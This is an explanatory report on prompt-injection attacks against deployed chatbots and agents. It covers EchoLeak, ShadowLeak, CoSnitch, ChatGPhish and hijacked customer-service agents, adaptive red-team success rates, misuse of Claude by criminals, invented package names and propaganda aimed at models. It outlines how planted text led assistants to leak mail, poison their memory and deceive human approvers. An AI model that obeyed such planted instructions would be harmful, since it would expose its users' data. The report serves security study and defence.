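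In October 2025, Milad Nasr and colleagues showed in *The Attacker Moves Second* that attackers who adapt to a defence could defeat most of the published defences tested. Many of those defences had stopped nearly all the attacks in fixed collections. Developers now test with adaptive attackers themselves and publish some of the results, including bad ones.

The worst of these results is in the September card. For its coding tests, Anthropic uses Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that combines search, reinforcement learning and human ideas. Shade had been trained on the test's 40 scenarios against earlier Claude models, and in July it succeeded in 0.56% of its attempts on Opus 5. Gray Swan then trained a stronger version for longer and on more varied attacks. In September, that version succeeded in 90.93% of its attempts on the same model and scenarios.

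Some of the difference may come from Anthropic's filter, added in the September tests, which passes requests that look like hacking to Opus 4.8. Even the old attacker did better under these conditions, at 2.68%. But Anthropic confirms that the stronger attacker also succeeded against Opus 5 itself. The July rate looked negligible mostly because the attacker was weaker.

Filters that inspect incoming material reduced the success rate per attempt from 90.93% to 18.21%. Despite this large reduction, the attacker still succeeded at least once in all 40 scenarios, with 200 attempts at each. At a success rate of nearly one in five, most attackers would need only a handful of tries.

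The stronger attacker succeeded in 56.87% of attempts on Fable 5.1, but every success came through Opus 4.8, which handled about 64% of the requests. A safeguard meant to stop people using Claude for hacking had sent those requests to Opus 4.8, which was much easier to hijack. Fable 5.1 answered 2,826 requests itself, and none of those attacks worked. The extra safeguard therefore made hijacking more likely, contrary to the usual assumption that adding a layer of defence can at worst have no effect. Anthropic says it is working on how its filters interact.

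### Why the rates may be too low or too high

Anthropic designed the browser test itself, so the results deserve the same suspicion as OpenAI's tests with GPT-Red. Gray Swan's work is more independent, but Anthropic is one of the sponsors of its competition. Honest mistakes can also distort results. Gray Swan discovered that some tests labelled as running without extended thinking, the reasoning a model does before it answers, had run with it. The correction raised the figure for Opus 5 without thinking on the screen-operating test from 0.39% in July to 3.57% in September, about nine times as high.

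The comparison with rivals is also uneven. On Gray Swan's benchmark, Claude models ran without their special protection against prompt injection, while other companies' models ran with whatever protection their public versions include. This should favour the rivals, so it doesn't explain Claude's lead, but another imbalance could. People tailor attacks to the models in a competition, and those models then do worse on the resulting benchmark. Gray Swan's July figure for Gemini 3.1 Pro has this problem. From September, Anthropic left out models that had been targets in the recent competitions.

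Other features of the tests make attacks look easier than they are. Participants in the competition could read the whole conversation before writing their text and knew exactly which action the agent had to take. A real attacker usually has to guess what the user asked and which tools the agent has. Shade refines its attacks on the same scenarios used to test it and gets 200 attempts at each, and nobody watches for suspicious failures. Dziemian and colleagues regard their rates as an upper limit on how vulnerable an agent is within a single turn, and Anthropic makes a similar point about its adaptive tests.

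However, real attackers can exchange several messages with an agent and adjust each one to its replies, which the single-turn limit rules out. Criminals can also choose goals that no scenario includes, and a stolen company mailbox may be worth more to them than a share of $40,000. Earlier Anthropic cards partly addressed this with a live bug bounty, in which outsiders attacked the newest model directly. In July the company was still setting up the bounty for Opus 5.

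### How far the numbers settle the argument

The companies are right that training helps. Opus 5 resisted the same browser attacks far better than Opus 4.8, and on Gray Swan's larger benchmark, about a quarter as many single attempts succeeded against Fable 5.1 as against Opus 5. Leading models were helpless against planted text a few years ago, but they no longer are.

David C of the NCSC and Willison are right that nobody should treat such progress as a guarantee. In July no attack on Opus 5 worked in 27 of the 40 coding scenarios, but in September the better-trained attacker succeeded in all 40. The NCSC's stronger prediction, that the flaw may never be completely fixed, remains open. Fable 5.1 answered 2,826 requests directly without a failure, which is encouraging, but the filter had already removed most of the requests, and those left may have been easier to handle safely.

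For an operator, the number of attempts an attacker gets matters about as much as the success rate per attempt. In September, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 0.4% of the time on average. If each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one attack will succeed at that rate is 55% in 200 tries and 6% in 15. An operator who watches the logs for failed attempts, as David C advises, and cuts the attacker off may therefore gain more than one who switches to a model twice as resistant.

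## Documented attacks on chatbots in public use

Security researchers have repeatedly used planted text to extract private data from chatbots in public use. As far as anyone has reported, the data came from the researchers' own test accounts. There is much weaker evidence that outsiders have done this to real users, and the strongest of it concerns advertising rather than theft.

Bing Chat, which Microsoft launched in February 2023, was one of the first public chatbots that could read the live web. Within days, users got it to reveal its system prompt, which embarrassed Microsoft but harmed nobody. Later that month, Kai Greshake and colleagues published *Not what you've signed up for* (2023), the first study of indirect prompt injection. They showed that hidden text on a web page could take control of Bing Chat when a user had the page open, and make it try to persuade that user to reveal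 personal details. They kept their test pages off the public web, so nobody outside the study encountered them.

Bing Chat could do little except search and talk. *AgentRedBench* (2026), a test of agents connected to business software, cites Greshake's study alongside EchoLeak, a 2025 attack on a chatbot that could also read a company's email.

### What the victim had to do

EchoLeak was an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers employees' questions using their company's e-mail and documents. The security company Aim found that an outsider could extract some of that material by sending an employee an e-mail, without any action by the employee. *EchoLeak* (2025), a paper on the case, reports that the attack got past Microsoft's filter for planted instructions and its removal of outside links, then sent the data out through a Microsoft service that Copilot had permission to contact.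 Aim published the flaw on 11 June 2025. The paper's subtitle calls EchoLeak the first "real-world" exploit of its kind. The attack worked on a real product, but Microsoft, which fixed the flaw, reported no known use against customers.

That same summer, the security company Radware showed that a similar attack, which it called ShadowLeak, worked on ChatGPT's deep research feature. If a user had connected the feature to Gmail, an e-mail with invisible instructions could make it look for sensitive messages and pass them to the attacker. The feature sent the data from OpenAI's servers, so the user's browser and the employer's monitoring software might record nothing, as *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out.

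In November 2025 another security company, Tenable, published seven flaws and attack techniques in ChatGPT. Tenable's *HackedGPT* explains that an attacker could use them to steal private information, including what ChatGPT remembers about its users. Some of the techniques served only to make an attack persist or to get around safety mechanisms.

ChatGPhish, an attack from May 2026, worked only if the user asked ChatGPT to summarize a web page. Permiso's *ChatGPhish* describes how text planted on the page could add a fake security alert, with a working link or a QR code, below a genuine summary. ChatGPT displayed the alert as part of its own answer. Loading an image from the attacker's server also revealed the user's internet address, browser type and time of reading. That is much less information than a mailbox holds, and the attacker could get a password only if the user followed the link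 and typed one in. But people who have learned to distrust strange e-mails may well trust a warning that seems to come from ChatGPT.

The CoSnitch attack required the user to click one link to Microsoft's genuine Copilot site. Copilot Personal, the consumer version, then carried out the attacker's request as if the user had typed it, even if the user closed the page immediately. In a test by the security company Varonis, Copilot retrieved an e-mail containing a password from a connected Gmail account. The attack could also reach calendars, stored files and old chats. In a separate method, attackers could plant instructions in Copilot's memory through a web page that the user asked it to summarise. Those instructions would remain until the user deleted them, even after a password change.

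The researchers found the weakness by asking Copilot about it. Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) recounts that Copilot kept explaining why such an attack was impossible, and that one explanation mentioned an undocumented feature that made it possible. Varonis had already found SearchLeak, a one-click attack on the business version of Copilot that exposed e-mails, calendar entries and company files. Daily Security Review's *CVE-2026-42824* (2026) reports that Microsoft fixed SearchLeak in early June, before Varonis published it on 15 June.

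Two attacks found by Check Point Research, part of a large security company, needed slightly more help from the victim. The first, published in March 2026, could leak the user's messages and uploaded files from an ordinary ChatGPT conversation. The victim had to use a request written by the attacker or a customised version of ChatGPT built by the attacker. In the second, published on 8 September, the attacker's text reached the victim as a suggested request or a shared conversation. ChatGPT then read the victim's Gmail and passed the contents to the attacker's own ChatGPT account while answering the victim's question normally. The only sign was a label beside the answer, which appeared after ChatGPT had read the mail, according to medianet's *Sicherheitslücke in ChatGPT entdeckt* (2026).

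Check Point also found a way to extract data from ChatGPT in Lockdown Mode, which is meant to prevent such leaks, and OpenAI fixed the flaw on 18 September, according to The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (5 November 2026).

### Customer-service chatbots

Unlike Microsoft and OpenAI, a shop or travel agency that adds a chatbot to its website usually doesn't have a large security team, and it may not know everything the chatbot can do.

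Inti De Ceukelaire, a founding member of the bug bounty company Intigriti, spent a few weekends testing customer-service chatbots, and companies paid him more than $50,000 for what he found. He presented the work at the DEF CON hacker conference in August 2026, without naming the operators. *Hacking AI customer service agents* (Ayoub and De Ceukelaire, 2026) describes a chatbot that would send a stranger's scam message to a customer from the company's real support address. Others handed over a customer's account data because they didn't check who was asking. In one attack, the victim only needed to have an out-of-office reply switched on.

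Companies were also targets. Some agents read everything that arrives in the support mailbox, including login codes for the company's accounts on other websites. An attacker who got the agent to pass on a code could take over the account. In another attack, someone posted a comment on a company's public forum about a discount code that didn't exist, and the chatbot could later cite the comment to customers as an official source. A furniture shop's chatbot would have the same weakness in retrieval if its software didn't mark customers' reviews as untrusted.

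The most worrying findings concern human approval, which OpenAI, the NCSC and CaMeL all rely on to some degree. It gives little protection if an attacker controls what the approver sees. Ayoub and De Ceukelaire found that an employee and an agent can see different text in the same e-mail. The employee sees a routine request and approves the agent's draft, unaware that the agent has read something else. Ayoub and De Ceukelaire also describe a message that imitates an earlier approval by the company, so that a $4,200 refund appears to be already agreed.

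Nobody knows how common such faults are among small operators. De Ceukelaire chose his own targets, and a write-up of successful attacks leaves out the chatbots on which attacks failed. *Pwn the Enterprise*, a researcher's newsletter, reports finding more than 3,500 possible targets on the open internet, all of them agents that businesses had built with Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for making them. In a demonstration based on one of Microsoft's example agents, an attacker extracted a company's whole customer database.

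### Old faults that planted text can reach

Most of these attacks combine planted text with a fault already known from other software. Copilot's website acted on a request because someone had followed a link. Web programmers call this cross-site request forgery and have guarded against it for about two decades. The two ChatGPT accounts were supposed to be isolated, but both could leave and read notes on the same internal service. TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* compares this to agents walking down the same hallway. Some customer-service chatbots accepted the sender's address on an e-mail as genuine, although anyone can forge it.

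The attack on ChatGPT relied on both planted text and a shared service that let two accounts exchange notes. The service was of little use to an attacker until the planted text got one account to open a mailbox. The text could have made ChatGPT read the mail without the service, but the attacker would have needed another way to get the contents out. The view that models can't separate instructions from data and the view that ordinary faults cause most of the harm therefore often explain the same attack.

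Vulnerability records also do not always separate chatbot flaws from older kinds of software flaws. GCVE (2026), a public database of software flaws, classifies a Microsoft 365 Copilot flaw from March 2026 as command injection, a category older than language models.

This overlap is useful to operators because the ordinary security flaws are usually easier to fix. Heaton (2026), in *Your chatbot can email people on your behalf. Who checked that?*, advises small firms to list every action their chatbot can take and ask how the person requesting each one is verified. He points out that even a chatbot with no prompt injection problem could be misused if nobody makes those checks.

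ShadowLeak is harder to explain this way. The research agent read mail and opened web pages, as it was supposed to, and removing those permissions would make it much less useful. OpenAI blocked the attack, but Radware then found a way around the fix "with modest effort", according to *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack*, and named the new version ZombieAgent. ZombieAgent could also plant entries in ChatGPT's memory, so that the attack carried over into later conversations. Blocking one route for sending data out doesn't stop the model from obeying the planted text, and an attacker can look for another route.

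### How long the repairs took

The table gives repair times for four attacks that used planted text and, for comparison, three flaws that didn't need it.

| Case | Planted text? | Reported | Fixed | Days from report to fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoSnitch, Copilot Personal | Yes | December 2025 | 18 August 2026 | 230 to 260 |
| EchoLeak, Microsoft 365 Copilot | Yes | January 2025 or later | By 11 June 2025 | 161 at most |
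| ShadowLeak, ChatGPT | Yes | June 2025 | Early August 2025 | About 30 to 70 |
| ChatGPhish, ChatGPT | Yes | 29 April 2026 | Still working on 29 May 2026 | More than 30 |
| Shared-conversation flaw, ChatGPT | No | 18 October 2026 | 26 October 2026 | 8 |
| McDonald's hiring chatbot | No | 30 June 2025 | Within a day | 1 at most |
| Chat & Ask AI | No | 20 January 2026 | Within hours | Less than 1 |

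Seven cases are too few to establish a rule, but the difference is large. An operator can close an open database by changing one setting. Stopping EchoLeak meant blocking an attack that had got past several protections, while still allowing the ordinary requests that look like it. OpenAI's eight-day repair suggests that it can work quickly when the fault is in normal web code.

Even so, Microsoft took a very long time to fix CoSnitch. It runs Copilot on its own servers, so it didn't have to wait for customers to install an update. Anyone else who discovered the flaw could have used it for at least 230 days after Varonis reported it. Varonis thanks Microsoft for its collaboration and gives no reason for the delay. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* adds that Microsoft hasn't explained how it fixed the problem.

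These repair times weaken the argument that fast repair can make attacks not worth the effort, since a criminal who can use an attack for seven months can justify putting a lot of work into it. They don't refute the argument, because in each case a researcher had reported the flaw privately, and a company would presumably repair a flaw faster if it saw criminals using it. Companies also find some flaws first. OpenAI told Check Point that it had already identified the problem behind the March leak, and it finished the repair on 20 February, according to Security Point Break's *ChatGPT Issue Could Have Enabled Silent Data Leakage* (2026).

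Fixes also differ in how much they prevent. OpenAI permanently closed the channel between ChatGPT accounts by retiring the internal service behind it. *Pwn the Enterprise* lists the Copilot Studio attack as fixed and records a bounty of $8,000, but explains that the particular injection the researchers used no longer works. An injection with different wording might still work.

### When a vendor says it isn't a flaw

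Permiso reported ChatGPhish to OpenAI through Bugcrowd, a company that runs bug bounty programmes, and received three different answers in three days. The first, on 30 April 2026, was that the attack couldn't be reproduced from the details given. Permiso sent a fuller report the next day, which was first classified as "not applicable" and later as a duplicate of an earlier one. On 7 May Permiso asked for the wider effects to be considered, and on 29 May it published its findings. CloudEagle's *ChatGPhish* (2026) reports that The Register, a technology news site, reproduced the attack the same day. Two days later, eWeek's *‘ChatGPhish’ Attack Turns ChatGPT Summaries Into Phishing Lures* concluded from the timeline that OpenAI apparently still had no fix.

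OpenAI's position is partly defensible. In the title of its first report, Permiso also claimed cross-site scripting, which means running an attacker's code inside a trusted website. Permiso dropped the claim from the revised title and doesn't demonstrate it in the published article. A company that receives many exaggerated reports has good reason to ask for proof. But "not applicable" is hard to reconcile with "duplicate", which implies that somebody had already reported the same problem. If so, OpenAI had known about it for longer than the 30 days in the table.

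De Ceukelaire found that hidden text in an e-mail could lead Chrome's built-in AI assistant to include a login code in a reply that also went to the attacker. Google's vulnerability programme for Chrome marked the report "Won't Fix". Ayoub and De Ceukelaire don't give Google's reasons. The victim had to ask the assistant to write the reply, which may have counted against the report, but that is a normal use of the assistant.

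Many of these disputes are about at what point a behaviour counts as a flaw. Ayoub and De Ceukelaire concede that most security teams would consider it merely worth noting if a chatbot e-mailed a stranger's text to someone. This behaviour becomes serious if the chatbot also trusts forged addresses and can change accounts. A bug bounty programme that judges each report separately can therefore dismiss a behaviour that another researcher later uses as part of a much worse attack.

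Vendors sometimes rate flaws in their own products as more severe than outside assessors do. Microsoft gave EchoLeak a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, while the US government's National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5.

### Who has used planted text outside research

The clearest first-hand evidence of these attacks in real use comes from marketing. Over 60 days, Microsoft (2026) examined links to AI assistants in e-mail traffic and found 50 distinct texts meant to make an assistant favour a particular company in later conversations. The texts came from 31 real businesses in more than a dozen industries, including health and finance. One of the businesses sold security products.

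The companies had mostly hidden the text behind buttons that offered to summarise a page with AI. The button opens the user's own chatbot with a request already filled in, so the chatbot receives the company's text as a message from the user. A ranking like OpenAI's gives such a message more authority than anything written on the page. If the chatbot stores the text in its memory, the user may get slanted recommendations weeks later without knowing why. Microsoft traced the practice to free tools advertised by their makers as a way to get websites cited by AI.

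Microsoft counted attempts, not people who received bad advice. It says the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour that others had reported. Its example of an executive who signs a contract worth millions because of a poisoned recommendation is hypothetical. The count covers only links that Microsoft could see in e-mail, so it probably misses most of the buttons on websites. It shows that ordinary businesses were trying this on the public without help from hackers.

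Incident databases add little to this. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that collects news about AI incidents and summarises it by machine. OECD's *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks* (2026) says that more than 50 companies were involved, apparently confusing the number of texts with the number of companies. The monitor also separates incidents, which caused harm, from hazards, which could plausibly cause it. OECD's *Vulnerability in GenAI Chatbots Exposed by Prompt Injection Attacks* covers a study by the security company Immersive Labs in which 88% of participants got a chatbot to reveal sensitive information. The monitor filed it as a hazard because nobody had reported harm. That is sensible, but a count of all the entries on prompt injection would include experiments as well as attacks.

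The published record contains no confirmed victim of the data-theft attacks EchoLeak, ShadowLeak or CoSnitch. How reassuring this is depends on who looked. Microsoft runs Copilot and could search its own records for signs of EchoLeak. Varonis says it has seen no evidence of anyone using CoSnitch, but as an outside company it can see only a small part of Copilot's traffic, and it stresses that the attack leaves very little for security software to detect. The GCVE record for the March flaw lists exploitation as "none", an assessment made two days after the flaw became public.

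Check Point says that activity that led to the compromise of Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, came from the same internal service that was behind the channel between ChatGPT accounts. This shows that the service was a real weakness, but not that anyone used the channel to read a ChatGPT user's mail.

Criminals may have had easier options. In the autumn of 2026, thieves were stealing keys and breaking into suppliers, which gave them data from many customers at once. Companies had also fixed most of the flaws described here before researchers published them, so criminals would have had to discover the same attacks independently. ChatGPhish, however, still worked on the day Permiso published the details.

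## Chatbots that help attackers or mislead their users

Criminals can profit from a chatbot without attacking it. They can open an account and ask for help with a fraud or a break-in. They can also exploit the chatbot's mistakes, for example by buying a web address that it wrongly tells people is their bank's.

### New abilities or saved time

Developers and security agencies agree that criminals use chatbots but disagree about what criminals gain from them. One view is that chatbots mostly save them time. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) found that offenders were fitting AI into their old ways of working rather than building new ones around it. For example, a scam network apparently based in Cambodia tried to use AI to work faster and make fewer mistakes. Richard Horne, head of the British agency NCSC, holds a similar view. Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’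 in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026) reports that he attributed the growing risk to weaknesses that organisations have tolerated for too long and that attackers can now find and exploit on a huge scale.

Google's security researchers have sometimes taken the opposite view. In November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) reported that attackers had moved beyond using AI for productivity gains and were using malware that uses AI to change its behaviour while it runs. The February 2026 edition again described productivity gains. In May 2026, Google reported the first case in which it believes an attacker used AI to develop a zero-day exploit, a way of using a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. The attacker planned to use it widely, and Google thinks it may have prevented that by finding the exploit first.

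Part of the disagreement is over who an ability has to be new to. Breaking into a company through a badly protected server is an old technique, but it's a new ability for somebody who couldn't do it last year. The NCSC uses "capability" in both senses. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC wrote in a November 2026 post that AI hacking tools give attackers no new capability, and also that they all contribute to "an uplift in capability".

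### What banned users had asked for

The most detailed figures on misuse come from *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), a study by Anthropic employees of 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. About 69% of the account holders had used Claude to develop tools for an attack, mostly malware, and 65% had used it to disguise malicious files. Only 6.5% had used it to move between computers inside a network they had already entered. Most of the account holders (80%) had misused Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, rather than chatting.

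So far this seems only to save time, since people who write malware were already writing it before chatbots existed. But Guru and colleagues scored each account for how worrying its use of AI was, and the share at medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months of the year to 56% in the second. More people with little or moderate skill were also using Claude during live attacks. The researchers say better detection may explain some of the rise. They also chose accounts they knew a lot about, and the score doesn't measure whether an attack succeeded.

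Individual cases give a better idea of the damage. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. The company chose the most notable ones, so they aren't typical.

| Who | What Claude did | Reach |
|---|---|---|
| Russian-speaking spies | Set up phishing sites, ran parts of break-ins and rebuilt malware that security software had detected | More than 20 organisations targeted; mail taken from at least eight |
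| Suspected members of the extortion group ShinyHunters | Searched for exposed passwords and keys, then copied data in bulk | About 200 client organisations through one software company alone |
| Chinese-speaking group that included two students | Looked for unknown flaws in security products | About 50 organisations targeted |
| One French-speaking political activist | Built break-in tools and a search engine for stolen personal data | 42 targets, at least 14 entered |
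| A French advertising agency | Wrote and slanted news stories for about 70 fake news sites | At least 8,913 articles, with few real readers |
| Russian-directed radio operation in the Central African Republic | Wrote scripts, staff contracts and forged government documents | Daily FM broadcasts |

Anthropic banned or removed accounts, added detection for similar behaviour and shared information with authorities and other companies where it thought this appropriate.

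The activist's case is the best evidence that chatbots give attackers new abilities. Anthropic judges that campaigns like this one would have needed many skilled people only a year earlier. But Anthropic sells the model, and nobody can observe what the same person would have done without it. Still, one person entered 14 organisations and built a working search engine from tens of millions of stolen records, and it is hard to argue that the model merely saved time.

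Anthropic also writes that none of the operations depended on an entirely novel technique, and that the change is in the cost. Two of its own cases fit awkwardly with the claim about novelty because they involved new software flaws, although attacking through such flaws is not new. The activist got into at least four websites through a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, a popular program for running websites. The Chinese-speaking group found several previously unknown flaws in a major security product.

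Chatbots make less difference in propaganda than in hacking. The advertising agency could publish in about 20 languages, but hardly anyone read the results. The propaganda with the largest real audiences was broadcast by state media, which could do this without a chatbot. Writing the text was apparently never the hard part of reaching people, whereas hacking was limited by a shortage of skilled labour, which a model can supply.

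Fraud probably lies somewhere between the two. Anthropic (2025) described a romance-scam bot, a shop for stolen payment cards and services that create false identities. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) also describes several scam cases, including romance scams. Fraudsters need to write fluently in the victim's language and keep replying, and chatbots are good at both. Fraudsters also need victims and a way to collect the money. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) stresses that offenders typically combine AI with older tools such as websites and social media accounts.

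### What developers cannot see or take back

These reports describe only the offenders each company caught on its own service. OpenAI found that one Chinese influence operator used more than one company's models, so no single developer saw all the work. Anthropic can see propaganda as someone writes it with Claude, but relies on outside research to learn what happens after it is published. The number of banned accounts may rise because crime is rising or because the company is looking harder.

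Bans also work poorly against attackers who use stolen access. The activist's campaign ran for a month on other customers' keys, so its traffic looked like theirs. A Russian-speaking criminal stole such keys by planting instructions in an AI company's testing system, a rare documented case of theft by prompt injection. Attackers can sometimes get around a chatbot's refusals as well.

Developers have even less control over models with downloadable weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who has the file can run it on their own computer, where the developer can't see the requests, ban the user or withdraw the model. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, found that two leading downloadable models performed about as well on hacking tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. AISI had measured a gap of six to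 ten months through most of 2025. If the gap stays near its current size, a criminal banned from a new closed model could get a downloadable one with similar hacking ability roughly half a year after the closed model's release.

Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers were issuing record numbers of fixes in September 2026, but nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. On 24 November the NCSC announced "a marked rise" since September in attacks assisted by AI. It attributed the low cost of these attacks largely to freely available hacking software combined with cheap downloadable models or illegal resellers. It thought that ordinary good practice could have prevented nearly everything it had seen. That supports the view that basic maintenance matters most, although attackers may now find within minutes a forgotten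 key that once would have gone unnoticed for years.

Current models can do much more than the criminals in these cases needed. On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both OpenAI models had taken over AISI's hardest simulated company network without human help in every run they completed. The testers had not deliberately left a way into the network, and an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never taken it over. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports 12 runs for GPT-6.2 Astra.

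AISI ran the tests with the models' safeguards against hacking switched off, so they don't show what a member of the public could get ChatGPT to do. The network also had no defenders responding to the attack, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. Even so, the claim that AI only saves time looks unlikely to remain true. Someone with no hacking skills who had an unrestricted copy of such a model could attempt attacks that would otherwise be far beyond their ability. Whether they get one depends on safeguards and on how soon a downloadable model becomes as capable. Anthropic found no misuse of its most capable models, Fable and Mythos, apart from one case of copying a model's abilities. Its safeguards on those models may work, or it may have missed the people who got past them.

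### Packages that don't exist

Chatbots can also help criminals by making mistakes. Programmers build most software partly from packages, ready-made pieces of code that they install by name from a public registry. The largest registries are PyPI, for Python, and npm, for JavaScript. A model that writes code sometimes recommends a package that doesn't exist, because its name resembles those of real packages.

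Anyone with an e-mail address can publish a package under an unused name, and neither registry reviews first uploads. If a criminal has registered a name the chatbot invented and uploaded malware under it, a programmer who trusts the chatbot's suggestion installs the malware. The criminal doesn't have to contact the programmer or tamper with the model. Security researchers call this slopsquatting.

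In a study presented in 2025, Joseph Spracklen and colleagues generated 576,000 code samples with 16 models to measure how often the models mentioned software packages that don't exist. On average, 5.2% of the packages that commercial models mentioned didn't exist, compared with 21.7% for open-source models. In total, the models invented 205,474 different package names.

Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave the same programming questions to five newer models in April 2026. The models invented between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they mentioned. The one downloadable model, DeepSeek V3.2, invented 4.8%, so the large gap between commercial and open models had disappeared, at least among the leading ones. The commercial models had hardly improved. The best of the five, Claude Haiku 4.5, had almost the same rate as the best model of 2024.

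Even the small improvement over the 2024 average may not be real. Churilov first compared names with the lists used in the 2025 study and got rates of 4.6% to 6.1%. In November he checked them against the live registries and found that some names counted as invented had been real all along. In some cases the code was correct, but the package has a different name in the registry. If the older study contains similar mistakes, its true rates were lower too. Both sets of rates also count mentions of packages, not answers; between 2.2% and 3.4% of answers contained an invented name.

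All five models invented the same 104 names. These are under 5% of the 2,282 names that Churilov confirmed, but they account for about 42% of the mentions of invented names. A criminal who registered one of them could reach users of several companies' models. The concentration also helps defenders, because a registry can block or reserve a hundred names far more easily than 200,000. PyPI already prohibits some names, and four of the npm names are in an organisation's reserved space, where outsiders cannot register anything.

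Criminals have apparently made little use of the method so far. Within about six months, someone had registered 25 of the 2,282 names, or 1.1%, and one of those packages contained malware. Churilov didn't inspect most of the others, so more of them may contain malware. He had accidentally made his list of shared names public on 30 April, but those names weren't registered more often than the rest. The sample was too small to reveal anything but a large effect. The models still suggested at least 23 names under which the registries had previously found and removed malware.

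Checking that a package exists before installing it stops only the invented names that nobody has registered, which would fail to install anyway. The dangerous names have been registered, so they pass the check. In *Names Can Hurt*, Raj and Sahu (2026) tested models that run on a programmer's own computer and found that half of the names their detector flagged already existed on PyPI, as poor-quality lookalikes of well-known packages. Their detector therefore also judges a package by its name and its record in the registry. Such a flag is a guess, and a lookalike isn't necessarily malicious.

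### Wrong addresses for real companies

The same mistake can affect people who never write code. In July 2025 the security company Netcraft reported that it had asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models where to log in to the websites of 50 well-known brands. The answers included 97 domains (a domain is the part of a web address that someone has to register). Of these, 64 belonged to the right company, five belonged to unrelated businesses, and 28 were unregistered, parked or empty. A criminal could register an unregistered one and put a copy of the company's login page there.

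The 34% figure is a share of the different domains the models gave, not of their answers, although newspapers reported it as chatbots being wrong a third of the time. If a model gives a bank's correct address 99 times and a wrong one once, each address counts as one domain, so the share of users who would get a wrong address could be much lower than 34%. Netcraft sells protection against phishing, and it tested one family of models that OpenAI has since replaced several times.

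Looking up an address on the web should prevent most invented addresses, but a chatbot can still direct users to a fake page that exists. Netcraft described a case in which Perplexity, a chatbot built around web search, put a fake page first when asked for the login page of the American bank Wells Fargo. Checking that the address existed would not have caught the error. The chatbot had to distinguish the bank's page from other existing pages.

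### Propaganda written for machines to read

Some people publish falsehoods online in the hope that chatbots will repeat them. Unlike prompt injection, this doesn't require putting instructions in the page. The chatbot is working as its developer intended when it treats the text as information.

The best-known suspect is the Pravda network, a group of websites that republishes pro-Kremlin material in dozens of languages. It publishes millions of articles a year but has few human readers, so researchers suspect that it mainly aims to reach search engines and AI models. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the claims in about 33% of 450 answers.

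That figure overstates the risk to an ordinary user. NewsGuard put each claim to the chatbots in three ways: as a neutral question, as a question that assumed the claim was true, and as a request from someone who wanted to spread it. The third is more like deliberate misuse than a user trusting a wrong answer. Later in 2025, a test by Maxim Alyukov and colleagues, published in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*, found a much lower rate. Of 416 answers from four chatbots, 5% repeated disinformation and 8% cited the Pravda network.

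Alyukov and colleagues also doubt that the network has succeeded in manipulating the models. The chatbots cited it mostly on subjects that reputable outlets had barely covered, so they had little else to find. Developers would have to clean training data that propagandists had corrupted, but if the problem is a shortage of good pages, a chatbot can say that it found no reliable source, and journalists can help by covering the claim. Both explanations could be true, though, since a propagandist who knows where coverage is thin can deliberately publish there.

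NewsGuard's broader test of false claims in the news found that chatbots repeated the falsehood in 35% of answers in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. The share of answers that debunked the falsehood also rose, from 51% to 65%. Both shares rose because the chatbots had gained access to the web and stopped declining to answer, which they had done for 31% of questions in 2024.

### What better models would change

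More capable models don't necessarily invent fewer packages and addresses. Models became far better at programming between 2024 and 2026, but the lowest rate of invented packages stayed at 3.6%, and in Churilov's test Claude Haiku 4.5 did better than the larger Sonnet 4.6. The test didn't cover agents that can look packages up, which Churilov notes might avoid the problem altogether. But if an agent also installs the package itself, a programmer no longer has the chance to notice an odd name.

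Accuracy helps less against planted propaganda, because a model can summarise its sources faithfully and still repeat a false claim if the only pages on a subject were written to spread it. The model also has to assess which sources are reliable and sometimes leave a question unanswered, but users and developers both tend to prefer an answer.

Misuse grows as chatbots become more capable and more accurate, because code that works the first time is as useful to a thief as to anyone else. Better safeguards can offset this on a developer's own service, but not in copies of a model that people have already downloaded.

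Rare mistakes may also do more harm each time they occur, because people check a chatbot that is wrong every third time, but few would check one that is wrong once in a thousand. None of these studies of wrong answers measured what users did next, so nobody knows how many would have installed the package or typed in the password.

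## How chatbots change after release and whether regulators can keep pace

Companies change their chatbots after release, often without announcing it. A chatbot that resists planted instructions one month may follow them the next, so even a careful test may be out of date by the time a regulator reads it.

### What can change under the same name

Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, sort changes to chatbots after release by where they happen. A developer can alter the model itself, by training it further or by storing its numbers less precisely to make it cheaper to run. The developer can also alter what surrounds the model: the system prompt, the filters, document retrieval, the tools, or the router, which is software that picks a model for each request. Abraham and Bucknall call an update silent if it materially affects what users experience and the company doesn't disclose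 it.

A model's name does not reliably show which version is running. Programmers who used DeepSeek's model under the name "deepseek-chat" got ten successive releases over nineteen months. A chatbot's memory can also change its behaviour for a single user without any update.

Suppose a tester spends March planting text in the furniture shop's customer reviews, trying to make its chatbot move Ana's delivery, and never succeeds. Any of these changes could make that result misleading in April:

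| Change | Who makes it | Possible effect |
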